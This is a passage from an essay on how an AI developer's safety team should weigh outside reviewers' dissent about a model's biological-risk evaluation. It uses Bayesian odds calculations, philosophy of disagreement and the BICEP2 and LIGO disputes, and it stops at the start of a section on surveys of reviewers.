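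Concrete questions work better. The team could ask her, "If ten untrained people tried the hands-on steps with the model's help and all failed, would you withdraw the objection?" If she says yes, the dispute is about method, and a test could settle it. If she says ten people are too few, it is about inference. If she wants graduates in the test, it is about the meaning of "novice". The team should put the same questions to a reviewer who approves of the finding, because people can also agree by mistake. Weinberger and Bradley point out that two communities may accept the same model and draw different conclusions.

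### What one objection is worth

If the questions show that the reviewer objects to the method and means the same thing by the threshold as the sub-team does, the team can treat her objection as evidence. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for one rule that tells people to stand firm or to give way. He recommends asking how likely this person would be to say this if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

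Let F mean that the finding is right and O that the reviewer objects. Bayes' theorem gives

P(F | O) = P(F) × P(O | F) ÷ P(O)

P(not F | O) = P(not F) × P(O | not F) ÷ P(O)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(O) and leaves a simple rule:

odds after the objection = odds before × P(O | F) ÷ P(O | not F)

Suppose you are 95% confident in a finding, which is odds of 19 to 1, and a reviewer disagrees. She objects to 80% of wrong findings and 20% of right ones. Her objection therefore multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or one quarter, which lowers them to 4.75 to 1, a confidence of about 83%.

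Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 findings that each deserve 95% confidence, about 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The reviewer objects to 190 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so 83% of her 230 objections are to findings that are right. A good reviewer who objects to a well-supported finding is therefore still probably mistaken. But her objection raises the chance that the finding is wrong from 5% to 17%, which lowers the chance that all five of the safety team's findings are right from 0.77 to 0.67.

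An objection from a reviewer who objects to nearly everything lowers confidence much less. If she objects to 90% of wrong findings and 75% of right ones, her objection lowers the odds only to about 15.8 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Her approval would change the team's confidence more, raising it to 0.98, because she approves of 25% of right findings and 10% of wrong ones. In Mulligan's example, a conservative colleague surprises you by calling a tax rise on the rich just, which gives you a reason to think so too.

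The team will seldom know these percentages, so it should try several. With 70% and 30% in place of 80% and 20%, confidence falls to 0.89, and with 90% and 10% it falls to 0.68. The starting figure matters even more. If the team starts from the sub-team's record in the earlier example, seven correct predictions out of nine, instead of the stated 95%, the odds begin at 3.5 to 1, and an objection with the original 80% and 20% lowers confidence to 0.47. One objection can therefore leave the finding fairly secure or about as likely to be wrong as right, depending on how well justified the 95% was.

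The percentages should also describe the particular objection. A reviewer may express vague doubts about many sound findings but rarely name a specific missing step in one. If she names a missing step in 5% of right findings and 40% of wrong ones, that objection multiplies the odds that the finding is right by one eighth, and confidence falls to 0.70. A team that records only "one reviewer objected" can't tell which kind of objection she made.

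### Whether a second objector adds anything

A second outside biologist now writes in to say that she objects too. The team must multiply the odds again, this time by

P(she objects | the first reviewer objected, F) ÷ P(she objects | the first reviewer objected, not F)

If the second reviewer assessed the tests by herself and is as good as the first, her objection multiplies the odds by another quarter. The odds fall to about 1.2 to 1 and confidence to 0.54. If she repeats whatever the first reviewer says, she was certain to object in either case, so the fraction is 1 and confidence stays at 0.83.

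Goldman's example of a guru and his followers illustrates the same point. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe the dispute that followed. Goldman did not require the second person to be completely independent, only to have some chance of catching a mistake. On his view, creationists would not outweigh evolutionary biologists just by outnumbering them.

David Coady objected that followers may be good at judging whom to follow. People with no skill at forecasting the weather can still be good judges of forecasters. If several sensible people who know a forecaster's record all repeat her forecast, that is some evidence that she is reliable, and therefore that the forecast is right. Likewise, the second biologist may never have looked at the tests but may have worked with the first reviewer for ten years.

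Lackey went further and rejected the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt illustrate her position with the example of a pizza that may have made someone with coeliac disease ill. Two food analysts test a sample, and Catarina finds gluten but Daniel does not. A third analyst, Abigail, was not there, but she knows and trusts Catarina and sides with her. Lackey would count Abigail's opinion, because Abigail would have held back if the claim had clashed with what she knew or if she had had reason to doubt Catarina. Lackey agrees that Abigail would add nothing if she repeated whatever Catarina said. But Abigail would then be too uncritical to count as an expert, so Lackey sees no need for a separate principle about independence.

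In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies anyone and nobody is irrational. There are two ways to tell a chick's sex, by its head movements or by its strut, and each is right 90% of the time. Dawn uses the head movements and says a chick is female, while millions of others use the strut and say it is male. If nobody misapplies either method, the millions count for no more than Dawn, and an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Lackey cannot dismiss the millions as uncritical, so some principle about dependence seems necessary after all.

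Barnett's own test is whether someone who knew how the people reached their opinions would have expected them to agree before hearing what they said. If their agreement was certain, the extra opinions add nothing. He applies this to a student, Chad, who copies Beth's exam answer after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. You learn from his copying that he judged her favourably, unless you already knew that, in which case you learn nothing new. His good opinion of Beth would have been worth just as much if he had missed the exam.

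This reply is compatible with most of Coady and Lackey's view. A follower's endorsement can be evidence about the expert she follows, but the team should count that evidence only once. If the team already rated the first reviewer highly because of her record, a colleague who vouches for the same record adds very little evidence.

The table shows how much the second reviewer's methods matter. Each row starts from 0.83, the value after the first objection. The percentages are again invented.

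| The second reviewer | Chance she also objects if the finding is right | Chance she also objects if it is wrong | Confidence after both objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first reviewer | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Reads the first letter and thinks it over | 60% | 90% | 0.76 |
| Assesses the tests by herself | 20% | 80% | 0.54 |
| Assesses them by herself and rarely makes the first reviewer's mistakes | 5% | 80% | 0.23 |

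The last row gives the two reviewers more weight than complete independence would. Barnett describes two students who are each right five times out of six. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is about 0.96. But if each is strong where the other is weak, so that they are never wrong together, they are certain to be right when they agree. Real reviewers will not be that complementary, but a safety team would do well to choose a second reviewer with a different background from the first.

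Keeping reviewers apart is not enough to make them independent. Two biologists who have never met may have learned from the same textbook that written tests predict laboratory skill badly, and if the textbook is wrong, both will be wrong. The team should also be careful with anyone who sums up other people's opinions. In another of Barnett's cases, a student asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may well be the most reliable of the four, yet her answer adds nothing for someone who already has the other three. The same applies to a review panel chair who reports the majority view to a team that has read every member's letter.

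Reviewers' approvals count as well as their objections. Lackey (2010) argues in *What should we do when we disagree?* that steadfast views cannot easily explain why you should give way when many independent peers disagree with you, and that conciliatory views give too much weight to a single dissenter when many other peers agree with you. Lackey proposes that the size of the change in confidence should depend on how well justified the belief already was. The odds calculation handles both problems. If three independent reviewers each object to 80% of wrong findings and 20% of right ones, and only one objects to a finding, odds of 19 to 1 that it is right become 19 × ¼ × 4 × 4, or 76 to 1. Confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.99 despite the objection.

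That result requires two people to have looked at the tests and approved, so people who never replied do not count. Weinberger and Bradley discuss mathematical modellers who claimed to have explained how stem cells develop. Most stem cell biologists ignored them, apparently because they saw no use for the models. Their silence is no reason to think they agreed. Similarly, a safety team that sent its results to ten people and heard from one has received only one review.

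### When the reviewer gives a figure

So far the reviewer has only objected. Suppose she instead reads the results and says she is 60% confident the model is below the threshold. The team now has two estimates and several common ways to combine them. The table also shows the results if she is more doubtful and says 35%.

| Rule | Reviewer at 60% | Reviewer at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities equally | 0.78 | 0.65 |
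| Average the log-odds equally | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Average the probabilities, with weights of 0.8 for the sub-team and 0.2 for the reviewer | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Average the log-odds, with the same weights | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Weber describes the equal average of probabilities as the standard interpretation of the equal weight view. Averaging the log-odds equally instead means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. For the odds here, 19 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, this gives √28.5, or about 5.3 to 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 19^0.8 × 1.5^0.2, or about 11.4 to 1. Multiplying the odds without taking a root gives 28.5 to 1.

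With the same two people, the team's confidence can end up at 0.78 or 0.97, depending on the rule it uses. The rules rest on different assumptions about what evidence the two have and how they might have gone wrong.

**Averaging probabilities** works when one of two readings of the evidence is correct and the team doesn't know which. For example, the sub-team and the reviewer might agree that confidence should be 95% if the missing steps don't matter and 60% if they do. If the team thinks there is a 20% chance that they matter, the ordinary rules of probability put its confidence at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%. The weights are the chances that each side is right about the missing steps, so they should not reflect rank or general esteem.

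Averaging can also suit estimates of a rate. Mulligan describes a model by Peter Morris and Robert Winkler that leads to a weighted average. For example, if the sub-team watched 20 novices and 19 failed, and the reviewer watched another 10 and 6 failed, the combined failure rate is 25 out of 30, or 0.83. This is a weighted average of 0.95 and 0.60, with the sub-team getting twice the weight because it watched twice as many people. The result estimates how often novices fail, not the probability that the model is below the threshold.

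**Averaging log-odds** makes sense when both people have seen the same evidence and each has somewhat misjudged its strength, because some of their errors may cancel out. It also handles later evidence consistently. If a new test halves everybody's odds, the team gets the same answer whether it combines the two opinions before or after the test. With an equal average of probabilities, it would get 0.63 if it combined them before the test and 0.67 if after.

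Multiplying the odds is the simplest rule that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues propose in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016). It suits people who have separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that the method in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own when the opinions are about objective chances. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the method when experts disagree.

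The reviewer at 60% raises the figure, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. They defend it with some justification, although it looks wrong because she is much less confident than the sub-team. Mulligan imagines two equally successful racing gamblers, one who judges horses by how they look on the morning of the race and one who relies on a mathematical system. If each is 80% confident in the same horse, averaging leaves the figure at 80%, even though two different methods have picked the same horse. Multiplying the odds gives 94%. Similarly, a reviewer who began undecided and reached 60% through her own experiments has found some extra evidence for the sub-team's conclusion, even if it is weak.

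The safety team's reviewer read the sub-team's results, so the sub-team has already used most of her evidence, and multiplying would count it twice. Mulligan says he can hardly imagine a real case in which two people's opinions are perfectly independent, so he thinks the rule is useless in practice. This is too harsh, since a second laboratory that repeats the tests with new participants may come close enough. But his warning applies to anyone who reviews a company's own data.

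Multiplying also assumes that the reviewer started at even odds. Suppose that nine out of ten comparable models have turned out to be below the threshold, and that both she and the sub-team began from that fact, at odds of 9 to 1. The sub-team's evidence then took it up to 19 to 1, while hers took her down to 1.5 to 1. Since the starting odds are in both figures, the team must divide by them once:

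combined odds = 19 × 1.5 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.2 to 1

A reviewer who says "60%" based on separate evidence might justify raising the team's confidence to 0.97 or cutting it to 0.76, depending on her starting confidence. The team should ask her what she would have said before she saw any evidence about this model.

Mulligan prefers a rule from the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish, which takes expectations into account directly. For one reviewer it is

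new confidence = old confidence + λ × (the figure she gives − the figure you expected)

λ represents how much independent insight she has. If the team's confidence is 0.95 and it expected her to say 0.90, but she says 0.60, then with λ set at 0.3 its new confidence is 0.95 − 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.60), or 0.86. If the team had expected her to say 0.60, its confidence would stay at 0.95.

The rule limits how far the team can discount a known sceptic. New confidence can never exceed 1, even if the sceptic is certain that the model is below the threshold. A team at 0.95 that expects 0.60 from her must therefore set λ no higher than 0.125. It cannot consistently believe that she has great insight, expect her to doubt the finding and remain at 0.95 itself. If it has been doing all three, it should have lowered its confidence before she wrote in.

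For the objection in the example, a weighted average of the probabilities is probably best, because the reviewer and the sub-team have the same results and disagree over whether one identifiable gap matters. The team can ask both sides how confident they would be if the gap did matter, then spend most of its effort estimating how likely that is. If the reviewer had run her own tests, the team should instead multiply the two sides' odds and divide by the odds they both started from. When the team can't tell which case it is in, it should report the range of answers these methods give.

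### Counting an objection twice

It is easy to count an objection twice when several people adjust for it in turn. Suppose the sub-team reads the reviewer's letter and lowers its own figure from 95% to 83%. The safety team, which has also read the letter, then takes the new figure and multiplies the odds by a quarter. The result is 54%, which would be right if two independent reviewers had objected, but only one has. Whenever the sub-team reports a new number, the safety team should ask which objections it already includes.

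The same criticism may reach the team again through a consultant, a journalist and a board member, none of whom has looked at the tests. The team may then count one objection as several. A short log of who first made each objection and what each later objector examined would prevent most of this confusion. It would also stop the team from merging two different objections because they share a conclusion. If one biologist complains about the missing steps and another finds errors in the scoring, the team has two separate problems.

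The reviewer's argument and her opinion can overlap in a similar way. If a statistician on the team can follow her argument and finds that it holds, the team should recalculate using the argument itself, and her belief in it then adds little. If nobody on the team can follow it, the team has to rely mostly on her opinion.

### Marking a reviewer down for disagreeing

A team has to compare its abilities with a critic's before the disagreement. Otherwise, a team that is 95% sure of a finding could conclude that anyone who rejects it must be a poor biologist, which philosophers generally regard as begging the question.

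There are exceptions. Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that disagreement can itself be a reason to downgrade the other person when your belief is very well justified and you know things about your own state of mind that you don't know about the other person's. In her example, which Mulligan discusses, a colleague suddenly denies over coffee that two and two make four. You can be fairly sure that you are not joking or unwell, but less sure about him. This exception doesn't apply to the safety team, because a judgement about what a novice could do with a model's help is nothing like simple arithmetic, and the team has no inside knowledge of the reviewer's or the biologists' state of mind.

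Even so, it can be reasonable to lose some faith in a reviewer. Suppose the team thinks she is equally likely to be good or useless. A good reviewer objects to 80% of wrong findings and 20% of right ones, as before, while a useless one objects to half of each. When she objects, the team's confidence in the finding should fall from 0.95 to 0.91. The chance that she is good should also fall, from 50% to 32%, because a useless reviewer is more likely than a good one to object to a finding that is probably right.

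It would be a mistake for the team to then use the 32% to recalculate how much her objection matters. It would get 0.93 instead of 0.91, and after another round 0.94. Repeating this would eventually bring the team back near 95% and convince it that she was incompetent, though it had learned nothing about her except that she disagreed. The simplest protection is for the team to write down its estimate of a reviewer's competence before opening her letter, and to use any revised estimate only for her next review.

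## When outside reviewers' dissent should override the sub-team

The outside biologist's objection has lowered the safety team's confidence in the biology finding from 95% to 83%. The model is probably still below the risk threshold. Whether the team should keep using the finding also depends on what it would do instead and how bad a mistake would be.

### Three responses to an objection

The mildest response is to reopen the question without overriding the sub-team. The safety team asks the biologists to answer the reviewers, and perhaps to run another test, but keeps using the biologists' finding in the meantime. The safety team overrides the sub-team if it takes the finding out of the case for release until someone has dealt with the objection. It also does so if it adopts the reviewers' conclusion, treats the model as above the threshold and says so in its risk report.

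Each response needs stronger grounds than the one before. Reopening the question takes a few days of the biologists' time, so the reviewer needs only to show that a check is worth making. Stopping delays the release. Adopting her conclusion requires separate evidence that it is correct. Her letter shows at most that the tests were incomplete, not that novices would succeed at the missing steps with the model's help. A team that is 83% confident the model is below the threshold would misreport its own view by writing "above the threshold".

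People easily confuse these responses. A biologist who hears that the safety team has overruled her may think the team now believes the model is dangerous, when it has only stopped basing a release decision on her finding. The team may also refuse even to reopen the question because the reviewer has not proved that the model is dangerous, though reopening it does not require that proof.

### Six conditions

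The literature on disagreement contains no agreed rule for this decision. The conditions below combine arguments from several parts of that literature, and no single author defends them all.

1. The objection bears on a premise that the conclusion needs.
2. The reviewers have the relevant skill and enough access to the evidence, or their point does not depend on access.
3. They are independent of the sub-team.
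4. They name a fault that someone can check.
5. The sub-team has had a fair chance to answer and has not done so.
6. Being wrong would cost more than waiting, once the team allows for how likely it is to be wrong.

| Condition | Reopen the question | Stop acting on the finding | Adopt the reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed premise | Required | Required | Required |
| Skill and access | Helpful | Required | Required |
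| Independence | Helpful | Required | Required |
| Checkable fault | Required | Required | Required, and a check has confirmed it |
| Fair chance to answer | Not needed | Required | Required |
| Cost | Not needed | Required | Required |
| Separate evidence that the opposite is true | Not needed | Not needed | Required |

An objection can be correct without changing the conclusion. If the reviewer shows that the sub-team miscounted its hours of testing, the biologists should correct the report, but the release does not depend on that number. The missing steps could change the conclusion, because the finding is about what a novice could do from start to finish.

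Skill matters because, as Hardwig argued, people without the training can seldom tell whether a criticism is any good. Access is harder to insist on, because a company controls what outsiders see. If only people with full access could object, the company could defeat any critic by withholding its data. Some objections also need very little access. Anyone who understands laboratory work and has read the list of tests can see that it contains no hands-on steps.

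Independence matters because the biologists' 95% probably already allows for any objection the reviewer took from the biologists' own list of limitations. Someone inside the organisation can also be independent. In The HPS Podcast's *Haixin Dang on 'Disagreement in Science'*, Dang describes a group of physicists who announced that they had observed neutrinos travelling faster than light. Some members wanted more tests before publication and did not sign the paper, and the result later turned out to be wrong. Dang says that collaborations put strong pressure on their members to agree. An insider who objects despite that pressure may deserve more attention than an outsider who risks nothing by objecting.

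A reviewer who says only that she is unconvinced gives the biologists nothing to answer and the safety team no way to know when to stop waiting. Her opinion is still evidence, and enough such opinions can justify overriding the biologists. If three independent reviewers as good as the first all object and nobody approves, confidence falls from 95% to about 23% under the odds calculation. The team should then stop acting on the finding, even if none of the three can say exactly what is wrong with it.

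Requiring a fair chance to answer protects both sides. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, set out the philosopher Helen Longino's four conditions for useful criticism in science: public places for criticism, public standards for judging it, equality of intellectual authority, and "uptake", which means that a community not only tolerates dissent but changes its beliefs over time in response. A company that files the reviewer's letter, or a sub-team that replies by listing its qualifications, has tolerated her dissent without taking it up. But the biologists need time to consider the letter. The safety team should give them a deadline, because otherwise the biologists could keep their finding in use by never replying. If the release decision is due before they could reasonably answer, the team should ask to postpone it by a few days.

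The safety team should reopen the question the day the letter arrives, because the objection concerns a step the finding depends on and a hands-on test could check it. If by the deadline the biologists have replied only that written tests are standard practice, the team has to consider the costs.

### What a mistake costs and what a delay costs

Suppose that releasing the model on a false finding would cost 50 units and holding it back for a month would cost 5. The units could be money or some broader measure of harm, as long as both figures use the same one. The team should hold the release if

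P(the finding is wrong) × 50 > 5

so the dividing line is a 10% chance of error. At 95% confidence the expected cost of going ahead is 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 units, which is less than the cost of the delay. At 83% it is 0.17 × 50, or 8.5 units, so the team should hold the release even though the finding is still probably true. People reason in the same way when they have a doctor examine a lump that is probably harmless.

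The result depends on how good the reviewer is. In the earlier examples, a somewhat weaker reviewer lowered confidence to 89%, which gives an expected loss of 5.5 units and makes the decision very close. A reviewer who objects to nearly everything lowered it only to 94%, so the expected loss is 3 units and the team should proceed.

This calculation assumes that a month's delay would certainly reveal any error. If the hands-on test would catch only half of the errors, holding the release at 83% saves 0.17 × 0.5 × 50, or 4.25 units, but loses 5 to the delay. The test has to catch at least 59% of errors to justify the delay. If the company holds the model back and checks nothing, it loses the month and then faces the same risk. This is another reason to ask for a fault that someone can check.

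The acceptable chance of error depends on how the finding will be used. In a trial with a few vetted users, a mistake might do 10 units of harm and a delay 2, so the team can accept up to a 20% chance of error and go ahead at 83% confidence. For a model that could do ten times as much damage as the one in the main example, a mistake does 500 units of harm and the limit is 1%. The team's 95% confidence would then have been too low even before the reviewer wrote in.

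The company bears most of the loss from a delay, while the public would bear most of the harm from a mistake. The company's leadership therefore has a motive to set the figure for that harm too low, so someone should write down estimates of both the loss and the harm before any objection arrives. The estimates will be rough, but they at least focus the team's argument on the right question, such as whether a mistake would do 50 units of harm or 20. At 20 units, the line is 25% and the release goes ahead.

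### A dust objection that held up

Two disputes in physics show how the conditions apply. In both, outsiders challenged a large team's claim to have found gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time.

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced a swirling pattern, known as a B-mode, in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The team interpreted the pattern as a trace of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. It reported a strength of r = 0.2, where r = 0 means no such waves. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves from the joint analysis of BICEP2* (2014) records the team's claim that the data disfavoured r = 0 at seven standard deviations.

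Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern, so the claim held only if the dust in that part of the sky was faint. According to the team's own paper, *BICEP2 I* (2014), the main uncertainty came from the lack of a map of polarised dust, which the Planck satellite would soon supply. Until then, the team used models that assumed roughly 5% of the dust's radiation was polarised.

Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, objected in May that 5% was probably too low a figure for the dust's polarisation. That figure matched a preliminary Planck map from a conference talk, but the map seemed to include unpolarised light from distant galaxies, which would make the dust look less polarised than it was. After correcting for this, they estimated between 8% and 17%. The strength of the false signal grows with the square of this percentage,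 so raising it from 5% to 8% multiplies the signal by about 2.6, and raising it to 17% multiplies it by about 11.6. At the upper end, dust could account for the entire signal BICEP2 detected.

The BICEP2 team's second argument was that its maps showed no significant correlation with the dust models. Flauger and colleagues compared the models with one another and found that they hardly matched. If the real dust had looked like one model, a comparison with another could have understated the amount of dust by up to a factor of ten. The lack of correlation was therefore weak evidence about how much dust there was.

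Flauger and colleagues did all this without BICEP2's maps, which were not public. Their estimates of the dust varied by about a factor of three, and the lower ones still allowed for gravitational waves. They said only that nobody could yet draw a strong conclusion about the early universe, and they named the measurements from Planck and from the Keck Array, a related set of telescopes, that should settle the matter.

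Outsiders did not all agree. Michael Mortonson and Uroš Seljak reached a similar conclusion to Flauger and colleagues at about the same time, but *Reanalysis of the BICEP2, Keck and Planck Data* (2017) reports that its own team initially found more dust than BICEP2 had estimated and still had a barely significant signal left. Some of the evidence was also rather poor, because both sides had taken figures from slides. *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014) objected that neither should rest its best evidence on "digitizing powerpoint presentations".

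By June, however, *BICEP2 I* acknowledged that one of the team's models could explain the signal if about 13% of the dust's radiation was polarised, and that public data could not rule this out. That figure is well inside the critics' range.

Planck's measurements in September showed that dust was about as strong as the whole signal. In February 2015 the two teams published *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015), which found strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for the waves. This did not show that the waves were absent. *Planck 2015 results. XX. Constraints on inflation* (2015) gives the result as an upper limit of r < 0.12 at 95% confidence.

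### A noise objection that did not

In September 2015, the LIGO observatory's two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, recorded a signal 6.9 milliseconds apart. LIGO announced in 2016 that it came from two merging black holes. The detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart so that local disturbances at one should be unrelated to those at the other.

In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals* (June 2017), Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues in Copenhagen asked for a re-evaluation of the detection. They subtracted the predicted signal from LIGO's public data and compared what was left at each site. The leftovers should have been unrelated noise, but they matched best when the group shifted one record by about 7 milliseconds, almost exactly the delay of the signal itself. The group did not claim that this noise had caused the signal.

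Ian Harry, a member of LIGO, published a rebuttal five days later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Strange Noise in Gravitational-Wave Data Sparks Debate* (2017). He could not reproduce the correlations and thought the group had mishandled a standard mathematical technique. The group replied that his code contained errors. He answered that he had already fixed the one they considered important and that it did not affect his result. An outsider without training in signal processing could not have told who was right.

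She could still have noticed a simple alternative explanation for the correlation, which the same article mentions. If LIGO had subtracted the signal imperfectly, a little of it would remain in the data from both sites, with the same delay between them. A real detection with a slightly inaccurate subtraction would therefore produce much the same correlation, so the correlation was weak evidence against the detection.

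Two outside physicists gave Quanta Magazine less convincing reasons for siding with LIGO. Robert Wagoner said that only LIGO's members were qualified to judge, because only they had access to the raw data. That would rule out every outside critic, and LIGO had released a lot of calibrated data. Steinn Sigurðsson said that outsiders rarely find major errors in a large collaboration. That is a reasonable starting point, but in 2014 the same reasoning would have favoured BICEP2.

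Later work mostly confirmed the simple explanation. Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, reproduced the correlation and traced it to a figure in LIGO's discovery paper. The figure was an illustration, with the predicted signal fitted by eye. With a properly fitted signal, the size of the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.37. Chance alone would produce a correlation of size 0.80 or more about once in 1,000 times, and one of size 0.37 or more about 40% of the time. LIGO had established its detection without using these leftovers, by shifting the two sites' data against each other millions of times to see how often noise alone would produce a match.

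Martin Green and John Moffat, who had no direct ties to LIGO, used their own method to recover the signal in *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data* (2017) and found that it agreed with LIGO's predictions. They put more of the blame on the Copenhagen group. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Studies Rescue Gravitational-Wave Signal From the Noise*, when they reran the group's code with the other site's data held fixed, the correlation at 7 milliseconds disappeared. Duncan Brown, a former LIGO member and one of Nielsen's co-authors, thought that both the figure and the group's methods were at fault. LIGO's own *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019) also acknowledges that the subtraction in the figure was imperfect, so the critics had found a real flaw, though it did not undermine the discovery.

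Jackson, Liu and Naselsky did not concede. In *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates* (2019), they found it suspicious that the better-fitting signal implied a black hole spinning at almost the maximum possible rate. When they refitted the signal over a short stretch of data, 60% of the correlation came back. This may matter for LIGO's claims about the black holes, but it does little to revive the doubt about the detection, because LIGO had also found the signal with searches that used no predicted waveform.

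### What the conditions would have recommended at the time

A fair test of the conditions must exclude the outcomes and use only what an informed outsider could have known in the month of each dispute.

| Condition | BICEP2, June 2014 | LIGO, June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed premise | Yes. The claim needed the dust to be faint | Possibly. The detection needed unrelated noise, but the leftovers might not have been noise |
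| Skill and access | Cosmologists without the maps, whose point did not need them | Physicists with public data, whose handling of it was in dispute |
| Independence | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable fault | Yes, with new dust measurements | Yes, with a better subtraction |
| Fair chance to answer | The team admitted that it could not rule out enough dust | A LIGO member had answered, and the exchange was still going on |
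| Cost | Better data would arrive within months | Astronomers would have had to disregard new detections |

In June 2014, a cosmologist about to build a theory on BICEP2's result should have stopped relying on it. She should not have concluded that the gravitational waves it reported did not exist, since even the critics did not claim that. In June 2017, an astronomer should have wanted someone to reopen the question about LIGO's noise, but should have gone on using its detections. An astronomer who stopped could have missed the collision of two neutron stars that LIGO detected later that year and 70 telescopes observed.

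In these two cases, the critics' access to data was a poor guide to whether they were right. LIGO's critics had more of the relevant data than BICEP2's critics did, but turned out to be mistaken. The most useful clue was how each side responded to the criticism. The BICEP2 team conceded the key point, while LIGO's supporters offered an explanation that anyone with the data could test.

Two cases are a weak test of the conditions, particularly since anyone drawing them up now knows how both disputes ended. The LIGO case was also closer at the time than it looks today. If nobody from LIGO had replied by the end of 2017, the conditions would have favoured distrusting a real discovery. A safety team that follows them will sometimes hold back a harmless model. If it holds back models that it is 83% confident are harmless, it should expect about five in six of them to be harmless.

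### Dissent in bad faith

Some critics object in bad faith, though neither group of physicists seems to have done so. Tobacco companies paid for decades of research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Similarly, a rival developer might secretly pay a biologist to find fault with the sub-team's tests.

In 2021 the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions for calling scientific dissent inappropriate: the process that produced it is politically illegitimate, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and it uses a standard of evidence outside the range the field accepts, for example by demanding far more proof of harm than anyone asks for elsewhere.

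Miller was answering Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who had argued that such tests are unreliable because a critic's motives are hard to establish and a critic with bad motives may still be right. Scientists also disagree about which standards of evidence are proper and which risks are fair, so people who apply such a test may condemn those who do not share their values. If they condemn a sound critic, others may become reluctant to speak up.

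This worry is especially serious for AI safety. Miller's condition about evidence can be applied only if there is an accepted range, and Barrett and colleagues found no standard for how much checking is enough for the most advanced models. His condition about risk is easier to apply, but it could count against the sub-team as easily as against the reviewer, because the public would suffer most of the harm if the biologists wrongly cleared the model.

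Miller also suggests asking whether knowledge best explains why experts agree or disagree. This question is useful for a safety team because the reviewer might object because she was secretly paid to, without having noticed anything wrong, and three biologists might all find a model safe because they share an employer.

The safety team can respond to the reviewer's dissent without first deciding whether it is legitimate. If a rival is paying her, her opinion should count for little, but the biologists can still check whether the missing steps matter. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's argument is a good reason not to dismiss her letter, and Miller's conditions help the team decide how much weight to give the parts nobody can check.

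### Whether a low bar gives every critic a veto

If a 10% chance of error is enough to hold a release, anyone who can raise a little doubt might be able to stop the company from releasing anything. Dang mentions a similar fear about her proposal that scientific teams publish minority reports. Oil companies, for example, might pay for dissenting reports on climate change. She replies that a written minority report can show exactly where the scientists disagree and so help to keep fringe views out.

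The costs in the main example show when the fear is justified. Suppose the team uses 100 findings that each deserve 95% confidence, so five are wrong, and that holding a release always reveals any error. As before, the good reviewer objects to 80% of wrong findings and 20% of right ones, while the habitual objector objects to 90% of wrong findings and 75% of right ones.

| Policy | Releases held | Cost of delays | Cost of errors that get through | Total cost |
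|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hold | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Hold when the good reviewer objects | 23 | 115 | 50 | 165 |
| Hold when the habitual objector objects | About 76 | 379 | 25 | 404 |
| Always hold | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A company that stops a release whenever a good reviewer objects does better than one that never stops. But if it gives the same power to a reviewer who objects habitually, it does worse than if it had ignored her. Letting one objection stop a release is therefore safe only if the team adjusts for how often the reviewer objects to sound findings. A reviewer who does this often loses the power to stop a release on her word alone, though she can still point out a fault that deserves a check.

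A determined critic could get round this by listing 50 omissions, each of which someone could check. The team need not hold the release for all of them. If an omission has a 1% chance of making the finding wrong, the expected loss from leaving it unchecked is half a unit, compared with 5 for a month's delay. The team can ask her which three matter most and what results would satisfy her, then have the biologists look at the rest as time allows. King and colleagues note that Longino, too, denies that every alternative view deserves equal attention. She holds that creationists' claims do not count as scientific knowledge, because creationists will not open them to effective criticism. A reviewer who ignores the sub-team's answers and repeats her objection similarly gives the team no new reason to wait.

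A hold must also be able to end without the critic's consent. The Copenhagen group was still defending its objection in 2019, after several teams had examined it, and astronomers would have been foolish to wait for its approval. The sub-team shouldn't judge its own answer either. The safety team could ask another biologist to decide whether the answer is good enough, ideally someone both sides accepted before the test.

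Suppose the company holds the model back for a month while the sub-team runs a hands-on test. The reviewer has agreed in advance that 20 novices are enough. If all 20 fail at the missing steps even with the model's help, the team can go back to using the finding, even if the reviewer raises a new objection. If 12 succeed with the model's help and almost nobody succeeds without it, the team has direct evidence that the model can help novices in a way the sub-team thought it could not. The team should then adopt the reviewer's conclusion, and the company should add the stronger safeguards before any release.

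## What outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments have found

The outside biologist in the example doubts the sub-team's finding itself. People who have reviewed real AI developers' safety arguments mostly accept the developer's conclusion but think the developer's reasons do not establish it. A safety team that confuses these two kinds of dissent may drop a sound conclusion or keep a bad argument.

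### A survey of 16 employees

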